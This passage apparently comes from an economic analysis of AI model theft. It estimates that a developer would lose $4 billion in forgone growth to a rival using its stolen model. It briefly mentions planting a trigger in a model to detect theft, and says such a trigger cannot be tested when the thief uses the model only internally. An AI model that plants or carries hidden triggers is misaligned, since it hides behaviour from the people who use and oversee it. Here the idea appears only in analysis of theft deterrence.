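If the developer in the example expected its revenue to double next year, losing a tenth of that growth to a stronger rival would cost it $4 billion, nearly three times the base-case loss. Customers couldn't refuse to buy a stolen product, because the rival would be selling its own model. The developer also couldn't test for a planted trigger, because the rival would use the stolen model only inside its own offices.
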